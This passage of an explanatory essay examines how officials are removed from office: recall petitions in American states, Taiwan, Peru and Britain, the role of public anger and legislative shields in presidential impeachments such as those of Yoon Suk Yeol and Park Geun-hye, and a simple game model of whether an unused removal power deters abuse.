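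Some states are stricter. In Washington, a judge must decide whether the charges, if true, would amount to misconduct before anyone can collect signatures. In Michigan, election officials check that the stated reasons are clear and factual, but not whether they are good reasons. Michigan's check is not much of an obstacle, since the state accounts for 18% of all the officials targeted since 2010, according to Ballotpedia's *2025 recall success rate behind 15-year average* (2025).

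Starting a recall campaign is easy, so many begin without enough people to finish them. In Oregon, an organiser tried to recall Cyrus Javadi, a state representative who had just switched from the Republicans to the Democrats. She needed 5,417 signatures by 8 December 2025 and submitted none. In one Arizona school district, three recall efforts between 2021 and early 2025 ended without a vote. Campaigners then began a fourth, which needed 2,943 signatures.

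A few dozen committed volunteers could collect that many signatures, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Many residents may want an official removed but leave the work of collecting signatures to others. Some campaigns probably had little support to begin with, and the signature quota screened them out as intended.

### The price of a signature

Larger recalls are a different matter. To force a vote on California's governor, Gavin Newsom, organisers needed valid signatures equal to 12% of the votes cast in the previous election for governor, or 1,495,709. They had 160 days. Some signatures always turn out to be invalid, because people sign twice, live elsewhere or aren't registered to vote, so organisers have to collect a surplus:

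signatures to collect = quota ÷ (1 − invalid share)

If 20% of signatures are invalid, the campaign must collect about 1.87 million, or 11,700 a day. Paying collectors an illustrative $8 per signature would cost $15 million, or $17 million if 30% are invalid. A campaign can therefore save money by checking signatures as it goes, and volunteers are more useful if they know who is eligible to sign.

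The campaign against Newsom relied heavily on volunteers and mailed petitions, and it was well short of the signatures it needed as its deadline approached in November 2020. A judge then granted 120 extra days because of the pandemic, which cut the necessary pace to about 6,700 signatures a day. A week later, newspapers reported that Newsom had attended a dinner party at an expensive restaurant while urging Californians not to gather. Organisers submitted more than 2.1 million signatures, and officials accepted about 1.7 million. Without the extension, the recall would have failed to reach the ballot, as the great majority do.

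### From the quota to the vote

Even a recall with overwhelming support can end up in court before it reaches the ballot. In Jackson County, Missouri, organisers needed 42,902 signatures to force a vote on the county executive, Frank White. They submitted more than 80,000, and officials verified 43,011, just 109 above the quota. Either nearly half were invalid or officials stopped checking once the petition had qualified. The election authorities then sued to delay the vote until November, but a judge set it for 30 September 2025, and 89.4% of voters chose to remove White.

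Local politicians can also refuse to cooperate. Ellis reports that council members in Festus, Missouri, as in Avenal, California, voted against a recall that had met its requirements, and its supporters went to court. California's constitution leaves less room for delay in recalls of state officials. According to GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*, the governor must call the election for a date 60 to 80 days after officials certify the signatures. (The lieutenant governor does so if the governor is the target.)

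Recalls that reach the ballot usually succeed, but the margin can be small. In May 2026, voters in Elmwood Township, Michigan, removed three officials with between 51% and 53% of the vote, and a prosecutor in Washington County, Idaho, survived with 50%.

### When staying home counts as a vote

Some countries also require a minimum turnout, which can defeat a recall even when most people who vote support it. In Warsaw in 2013, about 94% of those who voted wanted to remove the mayor, Hanna Gronkiewicz-Waltz. She kept her job because only about 26% of eligible voters took part, and the rules required roughly 29%. Poland's prime minister, her party colleague Donald Tusk, had encouraged people to stay home.

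When a recall requires a minimum turnout, a mayor's supporters can defeat it by staying home. Suppose a city has 100,000 eligible voters and a recall needs 30% turnout. If 26,000 people want the mayor out and 10,000 want the mayor to stay, turnout is 36% when they all vote, and the mayor loses. If the 10,000 supporters stay home, turnout is 26% and the mayor survives. The rule also makes the ballot less secret, since anyone seen at a polling station probably wants the mayor removed.

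Taiwan instead requires that votes for removal outnumber votes against and equal at least a quarter of eligible voters. In the example above, the recall would pass whether or not the mayor's supporters turned out. This rule can still protect an unpopular official when few people care enough to vote. In 2017, voters in one district favoured removing the legislator Huang Kuo-chang by 48,693 to 21,748, but he stayed in office because removal required 63,888 votes.

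### Newsom's 2021 recall

A recall in California needs only a majority of the votes cast, so turnout was not the issue there. In Newsom's recall election, 61.9% voted to keep him. The election cost taxpayers about $200 million, and the two campaigns spent another $100 million, according to Kate Wolffe (2026) of the news site CalMatters.

The ballot also asked who should replace Newsom if he lost, and 46 candidates ran. The leading one, the conservative radio host Larry Elder, got about 3.6 million votes, fewer than half the 7.9 million votes to keep Newsom. If a bare majority had voted for removal, Elder would have become governor even though millions more people wanted Newsom. Democrats discouraged prominent members of their party from running so that Democratic voters would have no appealing alternative to Newsom. This left voters to choose between Newsom and a Republican in a state where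 Democrats have a large majority.

The same type of ballot had worked against a governor in 2003, when 55% of voters chose to remove Gray Davis. Voters replaced him with Arnold Schwarzenegger, a film star who appealed well beyond the Republican Party, from a field of 135 candidates. Schwarzenegger received slightly more votes than were cast to keep Davis, but the rules would have let him win with fewer, which would have been less democratic.

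### Taiwan's failed mass recall

In 2025, campaigners in Taiwan gathered enough signatures to force recall votes in dozens of districts, but they lost every vote. The previous year, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had kept the presidency, but the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally had taken control of the legislature. The new majority cut the government's budget and made it harder for the Constitutional Court to rule on laws. In response, civic groups, later backed by the DPP, tried to recall KMT legislators.

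A recall in Taiwan starts with signatures from 1% of a district's voters, followed by another 10% within 60 days. Campaigners collected enough signatures at both stages to force recall votes on 31 legislators. Voters rejected 24 of the recalls on 26 July and the other seven on 23 August. In every case, more people voted to keep the legislator than to remove them, so none of the legislators stayed in office because of the turnout rule. A separate recall of the suspended mayor of Hsinchu also failed.

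A recall petition can succeed without enough support to win the vote that follows. If a legislator wins an election by 55% to 45%, the losing side can easily supply signatures from 10% of voters if it has enough volunteers. But to win the recall, it needs some of the legislator's own supporters to change their minds or stay home. Taiwan's campaigners had plenty of volunteers but did not win over enough KMT voters, and a campaign aimed at a whole party may have encouraged those voters to turn out.

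The KMT tried to retaliate with recall campaigns against DPP legislators, but none reached a vote. Prosecutors charged several party workers with forging signatures, including those of dead people.

### Why Peru had so many

The political scientist Yanina Welp describes Peru as the world's most intensive user of recall. In "Recall Referendums in Peruvian Municipalities" (2016), she counted more than 5,000 recall votes against local officials in 747 municipalities (45.5% of the total) between 1997 and 2013. About a third of the officials lost office.

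Peru required signatures from 25% of registered voters, which is a high quota, but many municipalities are so small that this meant only a few hundred people. It also required half of voters to take part, which was easy to reach because voting is compulsory.

Welp mainly points to weak parties and to rules that rewarded the losers of the previous election. Many local parties were little more than one candidate's campaign, and a mayor could win with a small share of a divided vote. The winning list then automatically received a majority of the council. A mayor who had won with 25% could be recalled without any voter changing their mind, because three-quarters had preferred somebody else. In Taiwan, by contrast, most of the targeted legislators had won around half the vote or more.

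Candidates who had lost local elections in Peru also had a reason to seek recalls. If voters recalled more than a third of a council, Peru held new council elections, in which those candidates could run again. Many of the people behind the petitions were defeated candidates or their allies. In the best-known attempt, in Lima in 2013, voters narrowly kept Mayor Susana Villarán but removed many of her allies on the council.

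In 2015, Peru stopped holding new elections to replace recalled officials and instead gave their seats to the next candidates on the same party's list. In 2017, fewer than 30 municipalities held recalls, compared with hundreds in 2012 and 2013. The drop supports Welp's explanation, though the same reform also limited recalls to the third year of a term, which would have reduced their number anyway.

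### Petitions that open automatically

British voters cannot start a recall at all. Under the *Recall of MPs Act 2015*, a petition to remove a member of parliament (MP) opens automatically after any of three events:

- a court gives the MP a prison sentence, even a suspended one, and it survives an appeal
- the House of Commons suspends the MP for at least ten sitting days, or 14 days in all, after a report from its Committee on Standards
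- a court convicts the MP of making false expenses claims

Local officials then notify every registered voter and keep the petition open for six weeks. If 10% sign it, the MP loses the seat without any further vote on removal. The MP can stand in the by-election that follows.

Six petitions opened between the passage of the Act and the 2024 general election.

| MP and year | What opened the petition | Voters who signed | Result |
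|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Paisley, 2018 | 30-day suspension over undeclared holidays | 9.4% | Kept his seat |
| Fiona Onasanya, 2019 | Prison sentence for lying about a speeding offence | 27.6% | Lost her seat; her former party held it |
| Chris Davies, 2019 | Conviction for false expenses claims | 18.9% | Lost his seat, stood again and was beaten |
| Margaret Ferrier, 2023 | 30-day suspension for breaking Covid rules | 14.7% | Lost her seat; another party won it |
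| Peter Bone, 2023 | Six-week suspension for bullying and sexual misconduct | 13.2% | Lost his seat; another party won it |
| Scott Benton, 2024 | 35-day suspension over an offer to lobby for gambling investors | Ended early | Resigned; another party won the seat |

The recall petition against Paisley fell 444 signatures short. Blackpool Council's *Recall of MPs Act 2015 (Recall Petition)* (2024) records that the petition against Benton had been open for less than two weeks when his departure ended it.

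Five of the six petitions ended with the MP out of office, partly because nobody has to recruit volunteers or pay for signatures. The 10% threshold is also low, and voters who want to keep the MP can do nothing except refuse to sign. But the petitions open only after a court or Parliament has found serious misconduct, so the cases are much stronger than in the average American recall. An automatic trigger would probably have a lower success rate if it covered weaker cases.

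Someone still has to start the earlier steps. The House of Commons Committee on Standards' *James McMurdock* (2026) deals with a social media post from August 2025. A fellow MP complained later that month, the standards commissioner began an investigation in September, and the committee published its report in November 2026. McMurdock objected that the complainant was a political opponent. Complainants may often be political opponents, but only one person has to complain, while thousands have to sign an American recall petition.

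The trigger also gives MPs a reason to fight over the length of a suspension, so party loyalty can still block a recall before a petition opens. Some members of the committee wanted to suspend Ferrier for only nine days, one day too few to open a petition. In 2021, Conservative MPs voted to put off a 30-day suspension for Owen Paterson, a fellow Conservative who had lobbied for companies that paid him. The government reversed its position the next day after a public outcry, and Paterson resigned.

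Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, resigned as MP for Clacton in July 2026. His resignation suspended two unfinished inquiries into undeclared payments, Young (2026) reported in *Farage quits as MP and forces Clacton by-election amid deepening row*. He won the seat back in the August by-election. The investigation then resumed and could still lead to a recall, Abraham (2026) wrote in *Farage has won Clacton. What happens next?* There was no verdict by 11 November, but the party was preparing for a bad one, Herbert (2026) reported in *Reform UK expecting 'harsh verdict' in Farage standards investigation, adviser says*. If a recall petition opens, Farage can argue that Clacton's voters have already judged him.

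Critics of the Act think it leaves voters with too little power. In *The Law I Asked For*, the blogger Mark Thompson (2026) describes a public meeting in 2009 at which his MP, Andrew MacKay, in effect lost his career over his expenses. Thompson later called for a recall law, but the one Parliament passed could not have been used against MacKay. It also gives voters no way to recall an MP over broken promises or bad policy, the usual complaints in American recalls.

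### Accountability or a second election

Supporters of recall say it holds officials to account between elections, while opponents say it lets the losers try again. There is good evidence for both, and which effect is stronger depends largely on who starts the recall and what they can win.

Voters often seem to judge officials individually. In Benson, Arizona, four city councillors faced recall on the same day in May 2026. Ellis reports that voters removed three and kept the fourth with 77% of the vote. In Cleveland Heights, Ohio, 82% voted to remove the mayor in 2025. The complaints were about late audits, an incomplete budget and high staff turnover, and had little to do with party. Newsom's victory and the Taiwanese results also suggest that voters don't approve every recall put to them.

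The choice of targets is more partisan. Taiwan's 31 recalls targeted most of the 39 KMT members whose seats were open to recall, and the DPP was six seats short of a majority. So many members of one party, and none of the other, are unlikely to have individually earned removal. Supporters would answer that the KMT members had voted together for the laws in question, so it was fair to hold them all responsible.

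Activists can also use recall against their own side. Julie Spilsbury, a Republican on the city council in Mesa, Arizona, endorsed Kamala Harris for president in 2024. The petition to recall her was about a housing project, utility rates and council salaries. But Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation whose chief operating officer had criticised the endorsement, helped collect the signatures and canvassed against her. She lost to another Republican, with 52.6% voting to remove her. Recall can thus add to the pressure on legislators not to defy their party, because party activists don't have to wait for the next primary to try to remove them.

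California's voters removed one incentive to use recall as a second election when they approved Proposition 5 in November 2026, with about 52% of the vote. They no longer choose a successor on the recall ballot for state officials. If voters recall a governor early in the term, the lieutenant governor serves until they elect a replacement at a later statewide election. If they recall the governor later in the term, the lieutenant governor finishes it. The official argument in favour, published by the California Secretary of State, was that nobody should be able to "weaponize recalls as a shortcut for partisan advantage". Republican lawmakers replied that the change would dilute voters' power.

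Both parties had an obvious interest in the outcome, since Democrats hold nearly all of these offices. The lieutenant governor is usually a Democrat too, so Republicans now have much less to gain from recalling a governor. There will probably be fewer recall attempts, as there were in Peru.

Josh Newman, the Democratic state senator who carried the proposal in the legislature, had lost his seat in a 2018 recall over his vote for a fuel tax. His removal ended the Democrats' two-thirds majority in the state Senate. Two years later, he won the seat back from the Republican who had replaced him. The amendment would have let him run for it sooner. According to Ballotpedia's *California voters will decide on amendment to eliminate successor election*, it lifts the ban on recalled officials running in the special election for their old seat.

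## How much public anger a removal takes

Few countries let voters recall a president. Elsewhere, public anger can remove a president only if it changes what legislators do or leads the president to resign. The research doesn't support the idea, common among commentators, that a leader has to go once outrage reaches a certain level. Scandal and protest greatly raise the risk of removal, but presidents often survive both, and a few have lost office without much public anger.

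### What scandal and protest do to the odds

Kim also studied the same new democracies from 1974 to 2003 to test what moves an impeachment attempt closer to a successful vote. Attempts went further when the president was personally involved in a scandal, had strong formal powers or faced hostile protests, and less far when the president's party held more seats.

Protests had a detectable effect only when they were about the president, not when they were general strikes or demonstrations against the government. Legislators can also try to impeach a president without a scandal, as Russia's did in 1999 with Boris Yeltsin over the war in Chechnya, among other charges.

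Protest is partly a result of impeachment drives as well as a cause. Only about 23% of the protests against presidents came before legislators had taken any step towards impeachment. Kim accounted for this timing but had no data on whether politicians had stirred up the protests.

Kim measured attempts at removal, while Hochstetler (2008), in *Repensando el presidencialismo*, looked at which presidents fell. The study covers 40 elected South American presidents between 1978 and 2003 and uses 25 years of a weekly newsletter to find every serious civilian effort to force one out early. Sixteen presidents faced such a challenge, and nine of them fell.

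| Who demanded that the president go | Challenges | Presidents who fell |
|---|---|---|
| Protesters only | 5 | 4 |
| Protesters and legislators | 6 | 5 |
| Legislators only | 5 | 0 |

If the nine falls had been spread at random across the 16 challenges, there would have been only a 0.5% chance that all five efforts by legislators alone failed. The size and length of protests also mattered. No president fell to a protest that drew fewer than 10,000 people or lasted a single day, although some larger and longer protests also failed.

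Scandal made a big difference as well. By Hochstetler's estimate, a typical president of the period, with a minority in Congress, market-oriented policies and no personal scandal, had a 16.5% chance of falling. A scandal raised that to 48.4%, while a majority in Congress lowered it by only five points. These figures are rough because they rest on nine falls. But an analysis by Kim and Donna Bahry of 22 falls on four continents linked them to protest and recession, and not clearly to scandal.

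Crowds demanding a president's resignation usually gather late in a crisis, sometimes because the president already looks doomed. *Instituciones, coaliciones callejeras e inestabilidad política* (Pérez Liñán, 2008) uses a measure that detects anger earlier. It counts how many of five groups (workers, public employees, peasants or indigenous movements, the urban poor and the middle class) protested against the government in a given year. The data cover 18 Latin American countries from 1980 to 2004, or 471 years of presidencies, 15 of which ended with the president leaving early.

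The study also tested the effect of a legislative shield, a bloc of loyal legislators large enough to stop a removal. It measured the shield by the share of lower-house seats that the president's party held. The table gives the president's estimated chance of losing office within the year, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Groups protesting | Party holds 30% of seats | Party holds 70% of seats |
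|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% (0.3–3.2) | 1.2% (0.2–4.2) |
| All five | 19.8% (8.4–39.9) | 11.9% (2.5–42.2) |

Even a president with few seats and all five groups in the streets had about a four in five chance of surviving the year. The model behind the table, leaving out inflation, is

log-odds of a fall = −4.76 + 0.45s + 0.757g − 0.376sg

where s is the party's share of seats and g is the number of groups protesting. For a party with 30% of the seats, each additional group multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The chance of a fall therefore climbs from 1.0% with no groups to 1.8%, 3.4%, 6.3%, 11.4% and 19.7%, with no sudden jump. But this type of model always produces a smooth curve, so it could not have revealed a threshold if there was one.

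Pérez Liñán warns that the effect of protest may be overstated. People march when they have reasons to, so the number of groups in the streets partly measures the strength of the case against the president. The evidence for the shield is weaker still. The last term in the formula, which represents how far the shield blunts protest, has a standard error of 0.639, well above its size of 0.376.

Seat share is a crude measure, however, because it misses allied parties and poor discipline. Gabriel Negretto's figures for 75 Latin American presidents, which Pérez Liñán also reports, show a much clearer pattern. Only 4% of presidents whose party had a majority left early, and 8% of those with a majority coalition. Among minority presidents whose party controlled neither the centre of Congress nor the votes needed to sustain a veto, 55% did. (These percentages cover whole terms, while the table above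 covers single years.)

The focus on Latin America may not matter much, because Hochstetler and Edwards found in *Failed Presidencies* that the research also helps predict what happens to presidents elsewhere.

### Anger without votes, and votes without anger

Hochstetler's results imply that Congress needs angry citizens to remove a president, but that angry citizens can do it without Congress. Pérez Liñán's imply that public anger is dangerous even to a president with a strong party, though perhaps less so. Kim's suggest that a hostile legislature and an angry public each help a removal attempt progress. Later cases show that legislators' votes can matter more than these results suggest.

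In July 2017, the pollster Ibope found that only 5% of Brazilians approved of President Michel Temer. Prosecutors had charged him with corruption, but he could stand trial only if 342 members of the lower house agreed. 227 did, and he finished his term. GIGA, a German research institute, cites Temer as an example of a president with a partisan shield. Hochstetler could answer that although Brazilians were angry, few were protesting in the streets.

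That answer doesn't work for Peru's Dina Boluarte. About 50 people died in the protests that followed her rise to power in December 2022, and many protesters wanted her to resign. Her approval was below 5% for much of 2025. Congress kept her in office until that October, when the parties that had protected her changed sides within a day, six months before a general election. Her approval could hardly have fallen further, so the decisive change was in Congress.

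Legislators have also removed presidents without the backing of public anger. Peru's Congress voted to remove Martín Vizcarra in 2020 although most Peruvians opposed it. Mass protests against Congress followed, and Vizcarra's successor resigned within a week. Paraguay's Congress removed Fernando Lugo in 2012 without mass demonstrations demanding it. Hochstetler's finding that legislators fail when they act alone was true of all five cases up to 2003, but it has not held since.

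Acting without public support can still backfire. South Korea's National Assembly impeached Roh Moo-hyun in 2004 by 193 votes to 2, although about 70% of the public opposed it. A month later, voters gave Roh's party a majority, and the Constitutional Court then reinstated him.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol's removal is a good test of whether more anger produces more defectors, because the Assembly voted on his impeachment twice in eight days. Yoon had long been unpopular. Fortune (2024) lists scandals including his government's handling of a 2022 Halloween crowd crush that killed more than 150 people, and a hidden-camera video of his wife accepting a designer handbag. By late November 2024, his approval in Gallup Korea's poll was 19%. His opponents needed only eight more votes to impeach him, but the Assembly had not yet voted on impeachment.

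On the night of 3 December, Yoon declared martial law on live television and sent troops to the Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote unanimously against martial law, and it lasted six hours, according to Good Authority's *South Korea survived this democratic challenge. What's next?* (2025). A Realmeter poll the next day found that 74% of South Koreans wanted Yoon impeached.

The first impeachment vote came on 7 December. Yoon apologised that morning, and the leaders of his People Power Party promised to arrange his early exit. Nearly all of the party's lawmakers then boycotted the vote. Only 195 lawmakers took part, five too few for a valid result, so the ballots were never counted. RANE's *Yoon's Impeachment Opens a New Chapter in South Korea's Saga of Political Instability* (2024) says that three members of Yoon's party supported the motion, but one of the three who took part said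 he had voted against it.

Over the following week, huge crowds kept protesting outside the Assembly and the evidence against Yoon grew. Officials' testimony suggested that he had ordered troops to stop the Assembly from meeting and had ordered the arrest of opponents, including Han Dong-hoon, the leader of his own party. On 12 December Yoon gave a defiant speech, calling martial law an "act of governance" and vowing to fight to the end. Han then urged the party to support impeachment, according to the financial news service MNI.

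On 14 December, the Assembly impeached Yoon with 204 votes. At least 12 members of his party must have voted in favour, and 11 members of the Assembly abstained or cast invalid ballots.

Greater public anger does not easily explain the change. Gallup Korea found that 75% supported impeachment that week, almost the same share as Realmeter had found before the first vote. Yoon's approval fell to 11%, but it had already been very low. The evidence and the party leader's position had changed, however, and Yoon's speech had ended the prospect of a voluntary exit. The members who had broken the boycott had also shown potential defectors that they would not be alone. All this happened within a week, so we can't tell from this case which change mattered most.

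The Constitutional Court had 180 days to decide whether to remove Yoon, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Yoon Suk Yeol's Declaration of Martial Law, Investigation, and Impeachment*. It took 111 days and removed him on 4 April 2025. In February 2026, another court sentenced him to life in prison over the martial law declaration, the Casimir Pulaski Foundation reports.

### Comparison with Park Geun-hye

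President Park Geun-hye's removal took longer to begin but had much broader support within her party. The approval figures are from Gallup Korea.

| | Park, 2016–17 | Yoon, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the crisis | 25% | 19% |
| Approval just before impeachment | 5% | 11% |
| Days from the main revelation or act to impeachment | 46 | 11 |
| Votes to impeach | 234 | 204 |
| Minimum number of defectors | 62 of 128 | 12 of 108 |
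| Days from impeachment to the court's decision | 91 | 111 |

The scandal was about the influence of Park's friend Choi Soon-sil, who had used their relationship to extract money from large companies. Even Park's opponents were slow to act. On 21 November 2016, a day after prosecutors called Park an accomplice, one opposition party started collecting signatures for impeachment, while the largest planned only to review the conditions for it, Fortune (2016) reported. *Betraying Democratization?*, a study of the Korean media, attributes the hesitation largely to the parties being unprepared for an early presidential election. Mass demonstrations pushed them to impeach her. The protests continued for five months, which the Carnegie Endowment (2017) attributes to their connection with a wider demand for reform.

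Support for Park's party fell from 34% to 12%, whereas 73% of conservatives still supported Yoon's party after his impeachment, according to the news service Korea Pro. This may be why nearly half of the legislators in Park's party defected, but only about a ninth of those in Yoon's. Legislators seem to have responded more to anger among their own voters than to the national mood, though two cases aren't enough to establish that.

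Yoon could easily have survived. Park's opponents held only 172 seats, and if Yoon's opponents had held the same number, the motion would have fallen 16 votes short even with the 12 defectors from his party. *How Citizens Reshaped the Path of Presidential Impeachment in Korea*, which compares Park with Roh, argues that having enough allies in the legislature to block impeachment doesn't protect a president once most citizens have turned against them. That was true of Park, but Yoon's allies still blocked his impeachment on 7 December, when three-quarters of the public were against him.

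### Severe acts and conspicuous ones

Yoon was not impeached over the Halloween crush, and Park stayed in office for more than two years after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014. Both disasters had high death tolls, but each president later lost office over something that killed nobody. Anger evidently depends not only on how severe the harm is, but also on whether people can see what happened, whether it happens suddenly and whether they can attribute it to the leader.

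The crowd crush was severe, sudden and visible, but police, city officials and ministers could all share the blame. Martial law was much easier to blame on Yoon because he announced it himself. IGCC's *The Rise and Fall of South Korea's Yoon Seok-yeol* adds that a small group around the president apparently planned it and that few people in the chain of command knew about it, so he could not plausibly blame subordinates.

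Clear public evidence can threaten a president over conduct that people had long tolerated. Peruvians had put up with years of abuses by President Alberto Fujimori, but his approval fell from 43% to 16% after a video in 2000 clearly showed corruption in his administration. In Colombia, by contrast, President Ernesto Samper was accused of letting drug traffickers pay for his campaign, but his party controlled the congressional investigation and the public never heard much of the evidence. More than 50 civic organisations joined a commission to follow the case, but nobody managed to organise mass protests, and Samper stayed in office.

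A sudden event also gives everyone the same moment to react, which makes it easier for people to act together. A slow decline in the economy or in the independence of the courts may do more damage without providing such a moment.

Different offences also anger different people. *Variation of Executive Instability in Presidential Regimes* (2009) divides the early exits of Latin American presidents into those that followed scandals, violations of democratic principles and unpopular policies, and argues that the type affects who leads the challenge to the president. Nobody seems to have tested the separate effects of severity, visibility, suddenness and attribution in real removals, and there may be too few cases to do so.

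### Why anger often falls short

A leader's supporters often judge the same conduct more kindly than opponents do. In "Turning a Blind Eye" (2013), a survey experiment in Spain, Eva Anduiza, Aina Gallego and Jordi Muñoz described the same corrupt act to every respondent but varied the politician's party. Respondents judged the act less harshly when the politician was from their own party, although this bias mostly disappeared among the most politically aware. A similar divide appeared in Gallup's last poll before Richard Nixon resigned, when about half of Republicans still approved of him, compared with 24% of all Americans.

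People can also agree that a leader did wrong but disagree about what to do about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea's Democracy Remains Vulnerable* reports that South Koreans across party lines thought Yoon was wrong to consider martial law, but that some of them protested against the prospect of the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, governing the country. Lee won the election that followed Yoon's removal.

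Anger may also fade before a slow procedure finishes. Support for removing Yoon fell from 75% in December to 57% in early April, just before the court's decision. Part of that drop probably came from conservatives returning to their side rather than from people losing interest. Pew Research Center found a similar decline after the attack on the US Capitol. In January 2021, 52% of Americans said Donald Trump bore a lot of responsibility for it, and a year later 43% did.

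But delay doesn't always help the leader, because a long investigation can build anger if it keeps producing new evidence. Support for removing Nixon rose from 19% in June 1973 to 57% in August 1974, as hearings and tapes revealed more. These polls measure opinion rather than attention, and there is little direct evidence that fading attention has saved particular leaders.

Each new scandal may also anger the public less. The psychologist Daniel Effron ran seven experiments with more than 3,000 participants for "The Moral Repetition Effect" (2022). People judged a misdeed as less unethical if they had already read a description of it, apparently because it upset them less the second time. This is good evidence that people react less strongly when they hear about the same offence repeatedly, but it may not apply to a leader's successive scandals, which usually involve new offences.

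The evidence that the public tires of a series of different scandals is weaker. When Kim counted a president's scandals in a year, instead of recording only whether there was one, the results did not change. Fatigue could explain this, or one scandal may be enough to mobilise everyone who can be mobilised. Leaders who survive several scandals also tend to have strong protection, so their later survival doesn't prove that the public has become numb. Repeated attempts at removal sometimes succeed, as when Venezuela's Congress removed Carlos Andrés Pérez in 1993 on its fifth attempt in 18 months.

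### Setting a threshold in advance

An obvious objection to any outrage threshold is that people identify it only after the fact. They judge whether the public was angry enough by whether the president fell, so no outcome could prove the threshold wrong, and it can't explain why the president fell or survived.

Pérez Liñán describes a similar problem with histories of single crises. The historian already knows the ending and looks for a chain of causes leading to it, which makes the result seem inevitable. Calling a crisis a "critical juncture" can also be circular, because we tend to recognise such moments by their consequences.

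It is easier to see now than it was at the time that martial law was more than South Koreans would tolerate. A few hours after the failed vote on 7 December, betting markets put Yoon's chance of being impeached by the end of the year at only 18%, even though everyone knew about the declaration and polls already showed a large majority for impeachment. By the time of his defiant speech five days later, MNI put the figure at 90%.

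Properly testing whether public anger predicts a removal would mean choosing the measure of anger, the cut-off and the deadline before the crisis, then applying them to every president, including those who survive. Suppose the rule is that a president will fall within the year if more than three of Pérez Liñán's five groups protest. That happened in roughly 42 of the 471 years, or about 9%. Only 15 presidents fell in the whole period, so the rule would have given at least 27 false alarms.

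Probabilities are more useful than a cut-off, and forecasters can score them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a removal and 0 for survival, so lower is better. The market's 18% forecast scores (1 − 0.18)² = 0.67 and its 90% forecast scores 0.01, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25. A single case is weak evidence about a forecasting method, and a proper test would need dozens of presidents and forecasts made at fixed times.

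Approval ratings would have been a poor guide to when Yoon or Boluarte would fall, since both had long been unpopular. A better measure may be the share of the president's own voters who want removal, polled every month with the same question. This measure fits the contrast between Park and Yoon, but the idea for it came from their cases, so a fair test would have to use other presidents.

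## Whether an unused power still deters, and what regular use does to it

A removal power may work before a crisis becomes public, because officials behave well or resign to avoid being removed, and then there is no removal to count. An empty threat also produces no removals, so their rarity alone can't show whether a power works.

### A threat game

Suppose a president can either behave or abuse power. Behaving is worth 6 units to the president, abusing power and staying in office is worth 10, and losing office is worth 0. If the president abuses power, tolerating it is worth 4 to the legislature. The value to the legislature of removing the president depends on the voting rules and party loyalty, say 7 where removal is easy and 2 where it would split the majority party.

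| Threat | Legislature gets from removing | Legislature gets from tolerating | President's best choice | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 7 | 4 | Behave | None |
| Empty | 2 | 4 | Abuse power | None |

Two countries may never have removed a president, even though only one has a president who behaves well. Counting removals creates a selection problem because they happen only where the threat has failed to deter, so the count leaves out every case in which it worked.

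Removals do occur in this game if the president is unsure what the legislature will do. If q is the chance that abuse leads to removal, abusing power is worth 10(1 − q), so the president does better by behaving when q is above 40%. Suppose 100 presidents all judge these odds correctly. If q is 10%, all of them abuse power and ten lose office. If q is 30%, all of them still abuse power and 30 lose office. If q is 50%, all of them behave and none lose office. A stronger threat therefore produces more removals until q passes 40%, and then produces none. Real presidents differ in how tempted they are, so the drop would be more gradual, but a low number of removals could still result from either a weak threat or a strong one.

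A harsher penalty can deter even when removal is less likely. Medieval English ministers who lost an impeachment could face ruinous fines, prison or execution, and *British Impeachments, 1376–1787* argues that a real risk of this would have made them less willing to carry out the king's policies against Parliament's wishes. If removal leaves the official with −20 units instead of 0, any q above about 13% deters. The framers of the US Constitution rejected such punishments, so an American president has to think removal fairly likely before the prospect has much effect.

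Presidents whose misconduct has come to light can also resign. If resigning is worth 2 units because it avoids a verdict, fighting on is better unless q is above 80%. So a president who abuses power and later resigns must have thought removal unlikely at first and very likely by the end.

### Telling a real threat from an empty one

Since nobody can observe q directly, the best evidence comes from officials whose odds of removal change. If the threat is real, they should resign when their protectors desert them, behave better when their support in the legislature weakens, and take more liberties when that support is secure. Their conduct should change little if the threat is empty.

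None of these signs is conclusive. Officials resign for other reasons, and a hostile majority brings subpoenas and budget fights as well as the risk of impeachment. Good conduct is particularly hard to interpret. Vermeule (2013), in *Conventions in Court*, points out that people who follow a constitutional norm only because they fear the consequences can easily claim to be acting on principle, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether they are.

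Richard Nixon's resignation fits the game well. He began covering up the Watergate break-in in June 1972, when removal looked very unlikely, and he was still fighting in July 1974, when the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over recordings of his conversations. One of them, released on 5 August, showed him trying to use the CIA to block the FBI's investigation. The ten Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee who had opposed every article of impeachment then said they would vote to impeach him. On 7 August, Republican leaders told Nixon that his support in Congress had collapsed. He needed 34 senators to survive a trial, and they estimated that he had fewer than 20. He announced his resignation the next day.

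The timing of Nixon's resignation is hard to explain without the threat of removal. Fear of prosecution would have been a reason to stay, because leaving office made him easier to prosecute and he wasn't pardoned until a month later. So counts of removals, and even of impeachments, leave out the clearest American success of the impeachment power. But the power had not deterred the Watergate cover-up.

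Barbara Perry, a historian of the presidency, told Medill News Service in 2024 that the Republicans who turned on Nixon had put the country before their party. That may be true of some, but many had defended him until the recording made doing so a serious political risk.

### Andrew Johnson after his acquittal

The case of Andrew Johnson is less clear. The House impeached him in 1868 for dismissing his secretary of war, but Republicans objected more to his obstruction of Reconstruction, their programme for the defeated South. The Senate acquitted him, but Kalt told Medill News Service that the impeachment "definitely succeeded in tamping down" the obstruction.

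Johnson's behaviour during the trial supports this. His opponents held more than two-thirds of the Senate, so he had good reason to expect a conviction. He let moderate Republicans know that he would stop interfering with Reconstruction, and he nominated a general they trusted as Secretary of War.

The evidence is weaker for the months after the acquittal. Johnson continued to veto Reconstruction bills, and on Christmas Day he pardoned the remaining Confederates. He did less damage than before, but he had less than ten months left in office, Congress was overriding his vetoes, and the Democrats had passed him over as their candidate. Kalt is probably right that impeachment restrained Johnson while he could still lose his job, but a weak president at the end of his term might have been fairly quiet anyway.

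A failed removal can restrain one president but strengthen the office for later ones. Posner and Vermeule (2008), in *Constitutional Showdowns*, note that the Supreme Court cited the Johnson episode when it upheld the president's power to dismiss executive officials. The law that Johnson had broken was meant to limit that power.

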